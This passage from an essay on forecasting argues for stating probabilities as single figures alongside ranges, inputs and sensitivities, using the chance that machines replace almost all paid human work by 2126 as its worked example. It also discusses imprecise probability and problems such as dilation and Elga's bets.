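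Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a number expresses a likelihood more exactly than a word does, and that saying 30% doesn't imply special knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. The figure describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. That is right as far as it goes, but readers of a published figure often can't ask, so its author has to state how much evidence there is.

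Another reply is that choices imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion now on a tax system that would save £10 billion if wages disappeared. Ignoring the delay, the spending is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. A minister who refuses to name a probability and leaves the money unspent is acting as though it were lower. Keynes accepted that people have to act as if they had done the calculation. But people sometimes overstate this reply, since the minister's choice implies only a probability below 10%, which could be 1% or 9%.

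Friedman and colleagues tested how precise a probability should be by rounding 888,328 forecasts of world events to coarser steps and measuring how much accuracy suffered. With only two steps, equivalent to "likely" and "unlikely", the average score was 31% worse. With three it was 12% worse, and with seven equal steps 2% worse. Superforecasters lost far more, about 40% on average even with seven steps. This is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions than ordinary words allow. However, the forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, so they don't support distinguishing 29% from 31% in a forecast for 2126.

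### Ranges in place of single figures

Some philosophers accept numerical probabilities but deny that a single one is enough to represent a person's opinion. Theories of imprecise probability use a set of probabilities instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a committee. Each member has an exact opinion, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for full replacement by 2126 range from 4% to 74%, the person believes it is neither certain nor impossible, but has no view on whether it is more likely than not.

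The main argument for giving a range is that evidence has weight as well as balance. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses has good reason to put the chance of heads at 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also say 50%, but only because they have no reason to favour either side. A single number can't distinguish the two people, but a range can, since the first would still give 50% and the second might give everything from 0% to 100%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi thought a person could see the evidence clearly and still conclude that any exact figure would be arbitrary. More reflection wouldn't help, as Weirich also argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, because it doesn't supply the missing information.

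People who prefer single figures reply that they can show the weight of evidence by stating how far new evidence would move their figure. After a hundred tosses of a coin, one more hardly changes an estimate of its bias. This approach works well for labour replacement. If a forecaster says that one good study would raise her probability for the demand factor from 40% to 67%, readers can see that little evidence supports the 40%.

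Ranges have their own problems, the strangest of which is dilation, where learning something makes a range wider. Suppose an oracle knows whether machines will do almost all paid work by 2126. She writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the opposite answer on the tails side, then paints over the markings that distinguish heads from tails. Before the toss, everyone would give heads a 50% chance. The coin lands with "yes" facing up, so it shows heads only if "yes" is the true answer. Someone whose probability for replacement is 4% to 74% must now give heads the same range. If "no" had come up, they would have had to give heads 26% to 96%. Either result replaces their 50% with a much wider range, and they knew before the toss that this would happen.

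Defenders of imprecise probability answer that each committee member reasoned correctly and that they were bound to disagree about what the word on the coin meant. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion occur in a wider class of theories, so the problem may not be specific to imprecise probability.

Very wide ranges are also hard to update. Someone who starts at 0% to 100% stays there after any amount of ordinary evidence, because such evidence cannot move a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. This makes "it could be anything" a worse answer than it sounds. Someone who starts at 4% to 74% and learns something four times as likely if replacement is coming moves to 15% to 92%, a higher range, though a slightly wider one.

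A range can also leave people unable to decide. The philosopher Adam Elga devised a pair of bets that shows the problem. In a version adapted to this question, the first bet pays £15 if full replacement doesn't happen by 2126 and costs £10 if it does. The second reverses those outcomes. With a range of 4% to 74%, the first bet has an expected value between a loss of £3.43 and a gain of £13.95, and the second between a loss of £8.95 and a gain of £8.43. A cautious person could turn down each of them. But taking both guarantees a profit of £5, and somebody with any single probability would accept at least one.

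Philosophers have proposed decision rules that forbid turning down both bets, although some of these rules give odd advice elsewhere. Hill (2018) defends an approach that also considers how confident the decision maker is in her beliefs. Roughly, she can act on her best guess when little is at stake, but needs beliefs that hold across a wider range of probabilities when the stakes are high. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities and applies them to climate policy, concedes that decisions under severe uncertainty remain difficult.

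Analysts can give both a single figure and a range, because the two serve different purposes. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that anyone can condense a range into a single, clearer estimate. Their example is the 2011 search for Osama bin Laden, when officials put the probability that he was living in a particular Pakistani town at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. A decision maker in his position needs the single estimate, but also needs to know how much advisers looking at the same evidence disagreed, which the single estimate leaves out.

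### A standard for defending a figure

These arguments suggest that an author should name the event being forecast, with its threshold, deadline and conditions, because "replacement" covers several events. To meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for process and evidence, the author should show the inputs, so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate. The author should also give a range and say which input contributes most to its width.

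Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give a reason to state what would change the figure alongside the figure itself. They divide confidence in an estimate into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could shift the estimate. The last of these matters to anyone deciding whether to act now or wait. When they asked national security officials to assess risky decisions, all three affected the answers. Finally, the author should round the figure, because a decimal place can easily create unjustified confidence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that expert knowledge can do harm when it creates such confidence.

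Stated to this standard, the worked estimate is roughly a 30% probability that, by 2126, paid human hours per adult will be under 1% of today's, with people still alive who could work. Reasonable inputs give anything from about 5% to 75%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about whether people will keep paying for human work once machines can do everything. Evidence that is three times as likely if that demand disappears as if it lasts would raise the estimate to about 50%, and equally strong evidence that it lasts would lower the estimate to a little over 10%. Experiments on what customers will pay for work labelled as human could supply such evidence.

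Rounding to the nearest ten points suits the middle of the scale but not the ends. The difference between 1% and 5% is a factor of five, which could determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

### Two bare claims

The support for a 99% chance that machines will eventually replace human labour depends on which event is meant. If the claim is only that machines will one day be able to do everything, the physical argument about brains gives it strong support. But a forecaster who started with a 10% chance that this never happens and used Davidson's central settings would now put that chance at 12%. Lowering it to 1% would take evidence about 14 times as likely if full automation is possible as if it isn't, and would leave no room for humanity dying out first.

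If she means that paid human work will actually disappear almost entirely, her claim is much stronger. All the ways that could fail to happen must have a combined probability of only 1%. Even if feasibility and adoption were certain, the chance that demand for human work ends would have to be 99%, well above the 80% used as a high value for 2126.

Unlimited time helps a forecaster who gives eventual replacement a 99% chance, because a preference for human work that has a steady chance of dying out each year will die out in the end. But she has to assume that this chance doesn't shrink as the remaining customers become more devoted, and that replacement is at least 99 times as likely as a permanent block in any given year. If the yearly risk of extinction or some other permanent block were 0.1%, replacement would need a yearly chance of about 10%. She could hold all these beliefs, but she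 would need reasons for them beyond the lack of a deadline.

The opposite claim, that the probability of full replacement ever happening is under 5%, also has to cover all future time. If the yearly chance of replacement started at only 0.1%, it would have to shrink by at least 2% of its value every year to keep the total below 5%. Someone who accepts 85% each for feasibility and adoption has to put the probability of demand ending below 7%. Someone who keeps that probability at 40% has to believe that the chance of machines being both able to do the work and widely used for it is under 12.5%, which is hard to reconcile with what AI systems already do.

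The first route is more defensible. If the threshold is 1% of today's hours, a person could say "under 5%" if she is very confident that adults will go on buying twelve minutes of one another's time a week. She could consistently say "50%" about a fall to 10%. Unless she states the threshold, her listeners can't tell whether she expects working life to continue much as it is or nine-tenths of it to disappear.
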